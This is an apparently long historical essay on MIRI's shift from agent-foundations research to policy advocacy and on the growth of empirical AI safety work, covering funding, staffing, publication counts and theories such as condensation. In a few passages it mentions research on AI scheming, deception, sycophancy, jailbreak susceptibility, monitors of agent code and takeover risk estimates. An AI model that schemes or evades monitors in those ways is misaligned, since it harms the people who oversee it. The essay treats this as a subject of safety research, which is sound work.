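The new strategy produced little at first. A member of the communications team admitted that MIRI's public output in 2024 had been quite small. MIRI had spent much of the year hiring, moving to a larger office and preparing longer projects. The Technical Governance Team did publish papers on how countries could check that others were keeping to an AI agreement, and on what tests of AI systems can and cannot show. The team also sent comments to several US government bodies and the United Nations.

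The largest of the longer projects was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025. They argued that if anyone built superintelligence with anything like current methods, it would kill everyone on Earth, and that governments could still prevent this. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and MIRI reported that members of Congress had told its staff that the book influenced their thinking. MIRI earned about $378,000 from book sales and royalties that year but spent far more than that to produce and promote the book. Its advertising spending rose from $250 in 2024 to about $350,000 in 2025.

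In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example of the kind of international agreement MIRI wanted, under which countries would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain kinds of AI research. Proposing restrictions on research was a major departure for MIRI, which since 2013 had tried to steer AI research by discovering better ideas.

MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years that December. It raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched their gifts with $1.6 million. More than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money, so MIRI kept a good part of its old support after the change of strategy.

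Early in 2026, MIRI received two much larger gifts: $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. His gift was larger than any of those grants. MIRI said the new money had roughly tripled its reserves. Its leaders could not have known in June 2024 that this money would come, so it can't have been a reason for closing the team. But by 2026 they had enough to pay for theory again if they had wanted to. MIRI said in late 2025 that it still supported a small amount of alignment research of its own.

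By then MIRI was spending more than twice as much on outreach as on research. In June 2026 its writers and analysts started AI StopWatch, an experimental channel for AI news and analysis. That month's newsletter, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), also covers six new papers that the Technical Governance Team was to present in Seoul at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. The papers were about how to govern AI rather than how to align it, and the conference was holding a workshop on technical AI governance.

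A worldwide halt would need China's agreement. In October 2026 MIRI updated a memo that collects statements made since 2017 by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures, as evidence that China is willing to work with other countries on AI governance. But a government willing to discuss rules for AI could still refuse to stop building it.

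## How empirical work came to outweigh conceptual work, 2016 to 2026

While MIRI moved from mathematics to policy, the rest of the field grew many times over, mostly by adding people who train, measure or inspect AI models. By 2025 only about 1% of technical staff at AI safety organisations worked on agent foundations, although ten years earlier many people had thought of AI safety almost entirely as mathematics about hypothetical agents. Agent foundations had always been tiny, and its share fell mainly because other kinds of research grew so much.

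### Counting people

A list of AI safety organisations compiled in September 2025 puts about 620 full-time staff in technical work, roughly twice the estimate for 2022. The list assigns each organisation to one kind of work. Adding up the staff of the organisations that were still active gives these totals for some of the categories:

| Kind of work | Full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly empirical | about 200 |
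| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations of AI models | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |

These figures are rough. The list includes Apart Research twice, and a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said that the center's count of technical staff should be about 18, not 10. The list counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability, although Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names thirteen safety teams there, only one of which is interpretability. The list also leaves out people who work independently, as former members of MIRI's team planned to do, so its count of eight for agent foundations is too low. But even three times that number would be less than 4% of the total.

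Arb Research groups papers and researchers with similar aims or methods into research agendas. The largest agenda is "iterative alignment", in which developers adjust a model's behaviour by repeatedly optimising what it produces. Arb Research guessed that more than 500 people do this, mostly on the teams that refine models at AI companies after the main training. It put most theory agendas at one to ten people each, and Vanessa Kosoy's at three.

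A year earlier, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) had estimated that more than 1,000 people worked on iterative alignment, and more than 100 each on evaluations and interpretability. The apparent fall from 1,000 to 500 probably reflects different guesses rather than lost jobs, since the reviewers spent only about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025.

The organisation list has 85 safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined, while Arb Research counts 500, mainly because it includes people who train a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. MIRI's leaders thought that such work left the central problem untouched. Even under the stricter count, interpretability and evaluations together have more than 25 times as many people as agent foundations, so the imbalance doesn't depend on the definition.

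### Counting papers

Theory looks much larger in some counts of publications. Jan Kirchner and colleagues, in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), used software to sort papers and forum posts into five clusters. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes the clusters as foundations, governance, human values, systems that learn to act in real or simulated environments, and "tools" such as classifiers and language models. Foundations was the largest, with 988 articles.

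That doesn't mean most alignment research in 2022 was theoretical. Theorists mainly published on the Alignment Forum, where a post can take a few days to write, and applied researchers mainly posted papers on the preprint server arXiv. Kirchner's group also missed many arXiv papers published after 2019, when applied work was growing quickly.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, made nearly the opposite selection, leaving out the forums. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed up the references of influential papers, and kept 383 in total. They called a paper theoretical if its main conclusions came from proofs, philosophical arguments, literature reviews or untested frameworks, and applied if its conclusions rested on data. About 10% of the papers presented theoretical algorithms with proofs, often without experiments.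 The largest group developed practical algorithms and tested them.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers into eight kinds by the risk they addressed. The rarest kind, "undesirable behaviour", contains the papers closest to MIRI's interests, such as those on corrigibility and on agents that can modify their own code. The most common was noise and outliers, such as in classifiers trained on wrongly labelled data. The search terms included "safe", "robust" and "align", so they found many papers by people not particularly concerned about superintelligence. MIRI's kind of research was probably never a large part of the field they describe.

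For the year to November 2025, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 65 outputs under its theory agendas, about 9% of the roughly 700 links it kept. It lists 57 outputs on attacking current models to find their weaknesses and 44 on sparse coding, a single interpretability method. Some work appears under more than one agenda. A reader from AE Studio, one of the groups covered, complained that its entry had correct links but invented titles.

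The reviewers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which somebody can already write a paper. This is a more serious limitation for judging MIRI's tradition, because MIRI's researchers wanted to work on problems before anyone could write a paper on them.

### Counting money

MIRI became a smaller part of the field even as its own budget grew. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, collects estimates from several sources. It gives total spending on AI safety of about $9 million in 2017. For 2023 it gives about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $11 million for academic research. It also estimates that AI companies were spending about $32 million a year. These four items come to $119 million. MIRI's share of spending was therefore roughly:

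- 2017: $2.1 million / $9 million ≈ 23%
- 2023: $7.1 million / $119 million ≈ 6%

The figure for companies is a guess, made by multiplying the likely size of each safety team by a typical salary and doubling the result to cover other costs. The plausible range is $19 million to $54 million, which probably leaves out much of the computing cost. MIRI also spent much of its budget on things other than agent foundations.

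Some private donors did not share the large foundations' preferences. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to it combined, and Vitalik Buterin gave $4 million.

The 2024 review lists the funding that some individual groups had publicly announced for 2023 and 2024:

| Group | Work | Staff | Announced funding |
|---|---|---|---|
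| Apollo Research | Evaluations and interpretability | 10–50 | $4,885,349 |
| EleutherAI's interpretability team | Tools for studying networks | 6 | $2,642,273 |
| Alignment Research Center's theory team | Formal explanations of what networks do | 1–10 | $1.7 million |
| Kosoy's agenda | Mathematical theory of agents | 3 | $123,000 |
| Dovetail | Mathematical theory of agents | 2 | $60,000 |

EleutherAI's team had about $440,000 per member, and Kosoy's had about $41,000. The Alignment Research Center also does theory, but about neural networks, and it raised far more than Kosoy or Dovetail. This suggests that funders objected less to mathematics itself than to mathematics with no clear connection to existing AI. Five groups are too few to establish this, and some funding may never have been announced.

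Some empirical researchers benefited more than others. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024, found that evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of the $28 million that Open Philanthropy had granted for technical safety that year. Open Philanthropy's other technical safety grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The writer classified most grants from their names alone, so the split is uncertain.

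### Jobs at AI companies and access to models

Companies have a commercial reason to pay for some kinds of alignment research. Customers want a model that follows instructions, and the training methods that produce one count as alignment in Arb Research's survey. Safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of the five companies the survey compared. But even 1% of a company with 5,000 employees is 50 people, several times the size of MIRI's Agent Foundations team.

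Company jobs also pay far more than university research. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the average computer science PhD student receives about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, recalled that OpenAI still had room for research without a commercial use when he was there, but he thought this had probably changed. Another former employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

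Companies hire for this work partly because its training methods visibly change how models behave. Expecting the same methods to work on far more capable systems requires further assumptions. Arb Research lists several, including that progress is smooth, that getting new abilities is harder than aligning them, and that training doesn't produce an internal process with its own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected these assumptions. A company can profit from well-behaved models today whether or not the assumptions are true, so the number of people it hires is poor evidence about who is right.

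Computing power adds to the companies' advantage. Less than a decade ago, a university team could train a language model on a handful of specialised chips, but training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Transformer noted, however, that access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

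This seems to have hurt theorists, even though they need no chips and few outsiders could compete with the companies' experiments. Krueger said that, for some researchers, work without access to the leading models "feels" less relevant. That is partly a matter of prestige, but it is also partly justified, because people with the newest models can make discoveries that nobody else can.

### Conferences and peer review

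The evidence that peer review gave empirical work an important advantage is weak, mainly because many empirical researchers avoid peer review too. Such an advantage would be plausible because reviewers at machine learning conferences know how to judge a new training method or benchmark, while Soares complained in 2018 that AI researchers had nowhere to report becoming slightly less confused.

Both theorists and empirical researchers have reasons to publish outside conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks even the fastest conferences are too slow, at about three months. Machine learning researchers usually post preprints instead, and many alignment researchers publish first on the forum LessWrong. Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities typically say they don't submit to conferences because everyone they want to talk to already works with them,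 they don't know how to write such papers, or they are too busy.

Journals rejected an early paper on logical decision theory, a relative of MIRI's functional decision theory. A forum writer thought the paper was good but believed that writing for publication often improves research, partly because it encourages people to combine theory with experiments. If so, MIRI lost a way to improve its research, as well as recognition, by publishing so little after 2018. Peer review is still probably one of the less important reasons for the shift, and it mainly affected what academics outside the alignment community thought of each kind of work.

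### Training programmes and funders

Many newcomers now enter the field through programmes that last a few months. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers. Transformer reported that applications had risen about twentyfold in three years and that MATS had become nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Two years earlier, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* had judged that MATS was short of money and that its results were good on average but varied widely.

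Mentors mostly teach what they do themselves, so a large branch of research can grow faster than a small one even if both are equally good. If a quarter of researchers each mentored two newcomers a year, then based on the staff numbers in the organisation list, interpretability researchers could train about 61 people a year and agent foundations researchers four. MIRI used to look for mathematicians with unusually similar taste in problems, which would have slowed the growth of its own branch further.

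Universities have similar incentives. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out a network's internal calculations step by step. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, explained its popularity this way: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

Dewey had already argued in 2017 that Open Philanthropy should favour research that brings in people who understand machine learning. The foundation's *A Call for AI Safety Research* kept this emphasis, basing its invitation on what "ML research today" could do to clarify and reduce the danger of misaligned AI. The foundation's preferences matter a great deal because it is "by far" the biggest funder in the field, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. It gave more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI in less than two years from January 2024, although this includes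 policy work. It also helps fund Arb Research's survey and is Transformer's main funder, so two of the best sources on the field depend on it for money.

Its choices reflect both results and fit, since Dewey had technical doubts about MIRI's agenda as well.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks funders have distorted empirical research too. He called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. His view has some support. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, the main tool for sparse coding, had performed poorly on practical tasks, and they gave the method lower priority. Arb Research still found 44 outputs on sparse coding that year. Some may have preceded DeepMind's report, but the total is some evidence that a method can stay fashionable for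 a while after bad results. Still, DeepMind's researchers were able to discover that their method was disappointing and published their findings, whereas MIRI never published what its secret programme had tried or why it failed.

### Faster feedback

Empirical researchers can also find out much sooner whether an idea works. In the recent paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, for example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do the research and chose ten kinds of failure that public tests can already measure, such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's rules.

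The procedure, which *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) sets out in detail, runs as follows:

1. Four agents survey earlier methods for treating the failure.
2. Five other agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the current results. Each searches for further ideas, ranks a few methods and writes up the best as a short paper.
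3. A monitor checks the agent's code before it runs.
4. The agent trains the target model within a fixed budget and sends it to a separate evaluator, which keeps some of the test data hidden.
5. The scores go on a shared leaderboard and the agents start again.

The agents continue for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop improving. The best methods significantly reduced the failures while mostly preserving the models' general abilities.

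Nobody could have run MIRI's research this way, because deconfusion can't be scored. Mathematicians can find out quickly whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem helps with alignment.

Fast feedback is the advantage of empirical work most closely tied to better results. A group that can test many ideas in two days will drop its bad ones sooner than a group that waits years for a consensus. But fast feedback also draws people towards problems they can already measure. MIRI worried most about failures that would first appear in systems clever enough to hide them, and good scores on today's tests provide little evidence about those failures.

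The advantage may extend beyond measurable problems. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated empirical researchers could do a huge amount of work testing ways to check other alignment research. They could also improve methods for detecting "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own goals. Under this plan, conceptual research would benefit only after the empirical work had succeeded.

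### Ahmed and colleagues on the AI safety community

In a 2024 study of how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined four ways its members produce and spread ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community, where recruiting and research reinforce each other. These groups included effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and longtermists, who give great weight to the far future.

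They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, follows online debates about AI, takes a job building language models, and reads forum papers on safety in the evenings. People like this carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed's group also gave some credit to a surge of funding in 2022 from the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. The community survived the loss of the fund, which had given an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August, according to the funding overview.

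According to Transformer, many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings influenced their decision to enter the field. People from the forums and reading groups that spread those writings then joined AI companies and empirical groups. MIRI persuaded many people that AI was dangerous, and some of them went on to do research that MIRI's leaders thought was mostly irrelevant.

Ahmed's group didn't set out to compare theorists with experimenters, so their study can't show whether the two judge results differently. They also left out parallel communities, such as researchers who focus on the harms AI already causes. Their account explains how ideas spread and gain influence, which could happen the same way whether the ideas were right or wrong.

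### A proposed code for alignment research

As empirical work grew, it remained unsettled what should count as a result. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that empirical alignment researchers have borrowed standards from ordinary machine learning that don't suit their problem. Most machine learning researchers try to show that a system can do something and report its average performance, whereas alignment researchers need evidence that a system won't do something, even in the worst case and even if it is trying to mislead them. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time would usually count as a success, but the remaining 0.1% could include a disaster.

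Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring scheme that conferences, funders and laboratories could apply. Among other things, it asks researchers to have independent teams check their claims and to keep a structured record of what remains uncertain. To see how far current practice falls short, Navaie examined ten papers:

| Practice | Papers that met the standard |
|---|---|
| Discussing limits or remaining risks | 9 of 10 |
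| Reporting worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 |
| Disclosing methods and materials adequately | 1 of 10 |
| Reporting completely | 1 of 10 |
| Citing an independent check of the main claim | 0 of 10 |

Ten papers are very few, and Navaie judged all of them without a second reader. If none of n papers in a random sample has some feature, the upper end of the 95% range for its true frequency, by the method Navaie used, is

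z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For ten papers the limit is 3.84 / 13.84, so independent checks could still exist for up to about 28% of such papers. If the planned sample of at least 30 also contained none, the limit would fall to about 11%.

All ten papers came from empirical areas: training with human feedback, attacks and safety tests, interpretability, and robustness. Conceptual papers might do better or worse, but the results show that researchers can run experiments without anyone else checking them. Outside reviewers had at least examined MIRI's proofs in 2016.

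Like Soares and Fallenstein in 2014, Navaie thinks that tests alone are not enough, because no finite set of them can cover everything a very capable system might do. MIRI hoped a theory would cover what tests miss. Navaie instead wants researchers to document their evidence so that others can challenge it, and says that following the code would not certify any system as safe. This is more achievable than MIRI's goal, but it still does not cover what tests miss.

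### The field's growth and MIRI's decisions

The founding dates in the organisation list allow a rough comparison with MIRI's three main decisions. The counts below include MIRI and exclude the duplicate entry.

| MIRI's decision | Technical safety organisations founded by then | Estimated yearly spending on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the engineering programme first (2017) | 10 by the end of 2016 | About $9 million in 2017 |
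| Gives up on that programme (December 2020) | 16 by the end of 2020 | $10 million to $50 million in 2020 |
| Puts policy first and parts with its theorists (2024) | 49 by the end of 2023 | At least $119 million in 2023 |

Some of these organisations, such as Google DeepMind, existed before they did much safety work, so the early counts are probably too high and the later growth was probably even steeper. More than three-quarters of the organisations on the list, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, began in 2021 or later.

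The decisions of 2017 and 2020 therefore came before most of the growth in people and money, and the hundreds of jobs that companies and new nonprofits created later could not have influenced anyone in 2017. Recognition is a partial exception, because Open Philanthropy's advisors already preferred machine learning research in 2016, when few people were doing it. But MIRI's leaders rejected much of that advice, and in 2017 they moved further from mainstream machine learning.

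When MIRI made its decision in 2024, empirical research already had most of the field's jobs and money. That may have made it harder to recruit theorists or to imagine the team having much influence. It also made the timing bad for the people who had to leave, because they began looking for grants in a year when the field's largest funder was putting most of its technical money into evaluations and cutting back on almost everything else.

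## What became of agent foundations outside MIRI

MIRI's leaders let the Agent Foundations team go because they had little hope that its work would matter in time. The actions of other funders and researchers since June 2024 give some indication of how many people shared that judgement, but the researchers could find money and prove theorems without showing that the work would matter in time.

### The former team

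The researchers left without a common plan. In a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, the outsider who had drafted an open letter against the closure wrote that they were helping the team find a charity to handle its money. The outsider expected this to work for most of the individuals, but the team had not settled on a leader or a shared agenda. The outsider thought the most likely short-term solution was an umbrella organisation for people with separate projects. Another reader preferred that option and thought a common agenda should grow out of people's own exploration.

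In the public record since then, donors have mostly funded individuals, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did with Sam Eisenstat in 2025. Abram Demski secured funding that year for both 2025 and 2026, according to his *Understanding Trust project update* (Demski, 2026). By January 2026 he was seeking donations for 2027 on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund.

Demski kept working on tiling, the question of when an agent will preserve its important properties as it changes itself. He published two papers through ILIAD, a conference on mathematical alignment research. In *Understanding Trust*, he and his co-authors treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. Its successor, *Communication & Trust*, assumed that every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is more realistic, since a robot might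 damage its own computer while moving a shelf. Demski called it an incremental improvement.

He has also trained newcomers, which he could do more easily in public than under MIRI's secrecy. In spring 2025 he ran a project with four mentees, two of whom became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*, and the group kept meeting weekly after the project ended. He planned to mentor in the MATS programme in summer 2026. He also planned to explain the agenda in videos, but he disliked listening to himself talk and had posted only two by January.

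Scott Garrabrant moved towards a related subject, and Arb Research's survey lists a paper by him and colleagues on "factored space models", which describe cause and effect between a detailed account of a system and a coarser one. The survey also includes people who were never on the team, such as Marcus Hutter, whose theory of ideal agents was a starting point for MIRI's 2014 agenda. He wrote a paper with Cole Wyeth on how such theories fail for an agent that is part of its world.

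### Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme

Other organizations were already hosting Kosoy's research when MIRI withdrew. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, had an American sister project for this research. The project hired Alex Appel in 2024 and supported a third researcher, Gergely Szucs. ALTER then began to separate this research from its other work. Kosoy now leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), directs AI research at ALTER and is doing a PhD on the same research at the Technion, an Israeli university.

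The programme builds on learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves how much data and computation a learner needs. Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, names three main subjects:

- How a learner can exploit the fact that complicated patterns are often built from simpler ones. A theory of this might explain why deep learning works on new examples, or lead to rival methods with strong guarantees.
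- Agents that reason about their own thinking, including their uncertainty about mathematics and the danger of mistakes they can't undo.
- Agents that learn about one another. A learner usually needs the truth to be among its hypotheses, but this is hard to arrange when the world contains other learners as complicated as itself. Infra-Bayesianism may avoid the problem because its hypotheses can leave part of the world undescribed.

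In 2025 Kosoy announced one paper on infra-Bayesian decision-making and another on ambiguous online learning.

CORAL's two members, Kosoy and Appel, had spent about $400,000 in the year before Kosoy applied for money to hire a third. That total was several times the funding the programme had publicly announced for 2023 and 2024. The money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor lottery, MIRI, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research. Arb Research also lists the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as funders.

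MIRI's contribution went directly to Kosoy. The application is undated, but ALTER still called ARIA's funding stream new in 2024, so MIRI was probably supporting Kosoy around the time it closed its own team, or later. MIRI had evidently not lost hope equally in everyone working on agent foundations.

Kosoy's application on a donation website to fund a third researcher raised nothing. That is weak evidence of what larger funders would do, but it fits the general pattern. Agent foundations researchers found enough money outside MIRI to keep experienced people working, but much less to expand.

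### Condensation

In 2025 Eisenstat published a theory of concepts that he calls condensation. He found conditions under which two descriptions of the world must contain corresponding concepts. This is relevant to the diamond-making puzzle from MIRI's 2014 agenda, because a system that switches to a new model of the world can keep its goal of making diamonds only if the new model still contains something that corresponds to a diamond.

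*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The librarian who organizes the notebooks tries only to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explain differential equations, a visitor who asks about both subjects makes the clerk carry the explanation twice. Putting the explanation in a separate notebook with both tags avoids the repetition. The librarian therefore has to identify the ideas that different subjects share. Ordinary compression doesn't have this effect, because the shortest version of a file can be unreadable until someone unpacks all of it, even to answer a single question.

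Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gave a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic carries one bit of information, and so does each choice of word. Compare three ways of filing this, by the number of bits a clerk has to fetch:

| Question | Least possible | Each word filed whole | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed only under words 2 and 3 |
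|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the arrangement with the topic under all three words is never wasteful.

In general, let X₁, …, Xₙ be the things people ask about, and let Y_S be the information filed under a set S of them. Anyone must be able to work out Xᵢ from the information filed under the sets that include i. The cost of a question about a set A is

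cost(A) = Σ H(Y_S | every Y_T with T larger than S and containing it), summed over every S that overlaps A

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to state a value. The clerk already has the more widely shared notebooks, so each new one counts only for the information it adds. No filing system can make cost(A) smaller than the entropy of the answers. Eisenstat uses the term "perfect condensation" for a system that reaches this minimum for every A.

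His theorem is that any two perfect condensations of the same data agree. For every set S, what one system files under S and all larger sets containing it exactly determines the corresponding part of the other system. In the example, two librarians who never met would both have to file the topic under all three words, whatever they called it.

Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, showed that this generalises an earlier agreement result about "natural latents". That result has a short proof. Suppose two people observe X₁ and X₂ and summarise what these share with concepts L and M. Either observation alone is enough to work out each concept, and once someone knows either concept, neither observation helps them predict the other.

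1. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
2. L is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂.
3. So, given M, L is independent of itself.
4. Only something with a fixed value is independent of itself, so M determines L. By the same argument, L determines M.

The conditions are demanding because every observation has to reveal each concept filed above it. The word "cat" reveals the topic, but one coin toss doesn't reveal how biased the coin is. Eisenstat has a more general theorem for imperfect condensations, with a weaker conclusion. He is also working on "almost perfect" condensations, in which a large enough group of observations reveals the concept. For example, there might be many dice of unknown bias, with each observation being the sum of two rolls. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) called his examples somewhat artificial and asked for better ones. He expects trouble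 with ordinary scenes, where a tree and its branches are too close in size for the theory to separate them cleanly.

Demski, who is enthusiastic about the theory, listed further limits. Some data cannot be condensed perfectly, or even nearly so. The theory ignores computation time. He also found it hard to justify assuming that a mind fetches everything with a matching tag, except by the good results that follow.

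Unlike MIRI's secret programme, condensation quickly attracted outside criticism and experiments. One reader pointed out that Eisenstat's definition treats two essentially identical models as different when a variable that never changes is added. Kirchner applied the cost formula to features extracted from small language models, including GPT-2. On the openings of children's stories, a sparse autoencoder, which finds features that are rarely active, did better than principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, and both did better than random features.

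The older method won when the model had to recognise which of 50 words was repeated. The autoencoder's best features each detected one word, so each was on about 2% of the time, while the other method's were on about 20% of the time. A yes-or-no feature that is on with probability p carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

or 0.14 bits at 2% and 0.72 at 20%. Four features of each kind can therefore carry at most about 0.6 and 2.9 bits, out of the 5.6 needed to identify one word among 50.

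So the formula can distinguish between ways of interpreting a network. Kirchner did not test Eisenstat's theorem, but suggested testing it by training two autoencoders from different random starts and checking whether they find the same concepts. Demski hopes the theory will help people define agency, alignment and corrigibility in terms that survive a change in how a system models the world. Even if it does, researchers will still need a way to make a system pursue what those concepts describe.

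### Theory that starts from neural networks

Other theoretical programmes grew in these years. MIRI's researchers mostly asked how an ideal agent should reason, and rarely had a trained network to check their answers against. The newer programmes vary in how directly they study networks.

**Singular learning theory** studies the many parameter settings that make a network behave the same way. Their geometry affects which solutions training finds. Researchers at the nonprofit Timaeus use the theory to detect when a network's internal structure changes during training, hoping to notice dangerous developments early. They can measure these changes in real networks, so experiments can reveal errors in the theory.

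**Computational mechanics** comes from physics and describes what a predictor must remember about the past. To predict a sequence well, a predictor must track how likely each hidden cause is. The theory gives the geometric pattern that these probabilities should form, and researchers at Simplex look for that pattern inside trained networks. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people work in each of the broader areas that contain these two programmes.

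John Wentworth's **natural abstractions** programme is closer to MIRI's. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) considered two agents that make the same predictions but may think in different concepts. They proved conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to be functions of the other's, and showed that no broader conditions guarantee this without further assumptions. If the conditions hold only approximately, the theorems still hold approximately. The theorems apply to any learner, so they could be tested on a neural network but don't start from one.

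The **Alignment Research Center** (ARC) wants to explain a network's behaviour mathematically, from its inner workings. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. Testers who try a million random inputs have only about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. A method that calculated the rate from the network's structure could find the danger without an example. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the next step as training the model until the estimated rate is acceptably low. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of full understanding by an algorithm, whereas most interpretability researchers accept partial understanding by a person.

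According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's researchers first tried to estimate low probabilities in trained models, then turned to simpler networks with random parameters to develop the theory. They still study neural networks, the kind of system that companies build, which agent foundations researchers usually don't. In *ARC progress update* (2025), Eric Neyman reported the fastest progress since he first interned there in 2022, mostly because the group had adopted a more concrete goal. A mathematician who reviewed the work in *ARC's research agenda* (2026) thought the mathematics was solid but its value for safety was unclear. The reviewer had applied to work with ARC through MATS and been turned down, but said they had mostly reached their conclusions earlier.

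Public funders also support theory of this kind. UK AISI has asked for research into why some training settings work better than others, and wants either a good theoretical understanding of such puzzles or reasonable assurance that they don't matter. Mathematicians can do this work, though it is very different from work on Löb's theorem.

### MIRI's line or theory in general

Some supporters of theory accept MIRI's verdict on its own line of work but don't think it applies to other theoretical research. One forum commenter agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the research MIRI had been funding probably wouldn't yield much, but was still optimistic about singular learning theory, computational mechanics, natural abstractions, and the use of incomplete preferences to design agents that have no preference about when they are shut down. The commenter thought MIRI's leaders had been aware of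 only one of these, natural abstractions.

This is a reasonable distinction, and the growth of the newer programmes makes it hard to read MIRI's decision as a judgment on theory. But the categories overlap. Eisenstat came from MIRI's team, and Arb Research classifies his theorem as work on natural abstractions. He wants to explain how agents come to share concepts without assuming that one set is correct for everyone, and he considers Wentworth's view too objective. Demski pointed out that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't yet reflect that difference. If natural abstractions deserved support in 2024, at least one member of the team MIRI closed was well placed to contribute.

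Researchers who kept working on the older questions think the newer programmes leave those questions open. A theory of how networks form concepts doesn't settle whether an agent will keep its goals when it can rewrite itself, the question Demski studies. Kosoy wants to prove that particular alignment methods work under stated assumptions, which requires a mathematical definition of an aligned agent.

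Paul Christiano's return to lead ARC in 2026 more directly challenges the idea that theory is too slow. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) guessed that existing methods have a 20–30% chance of failing before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they did, developers might gain months or years by delaying, but in a crisis they would have little attention for new ideas, so he wants researchers to prepare an alternative now. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He estimated that its work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%, which he considers an excellent return for a small group.

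A short deadline thus led Christiano towards theory and MIRI's leaders away from it. They disagree more about whether anyone has a theoretical plan good enough to bet on than about how much time is left. Christiano also thinks that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, whereas MIRI never had such a quick test for agent foundations.

### AI systems that prove theorems

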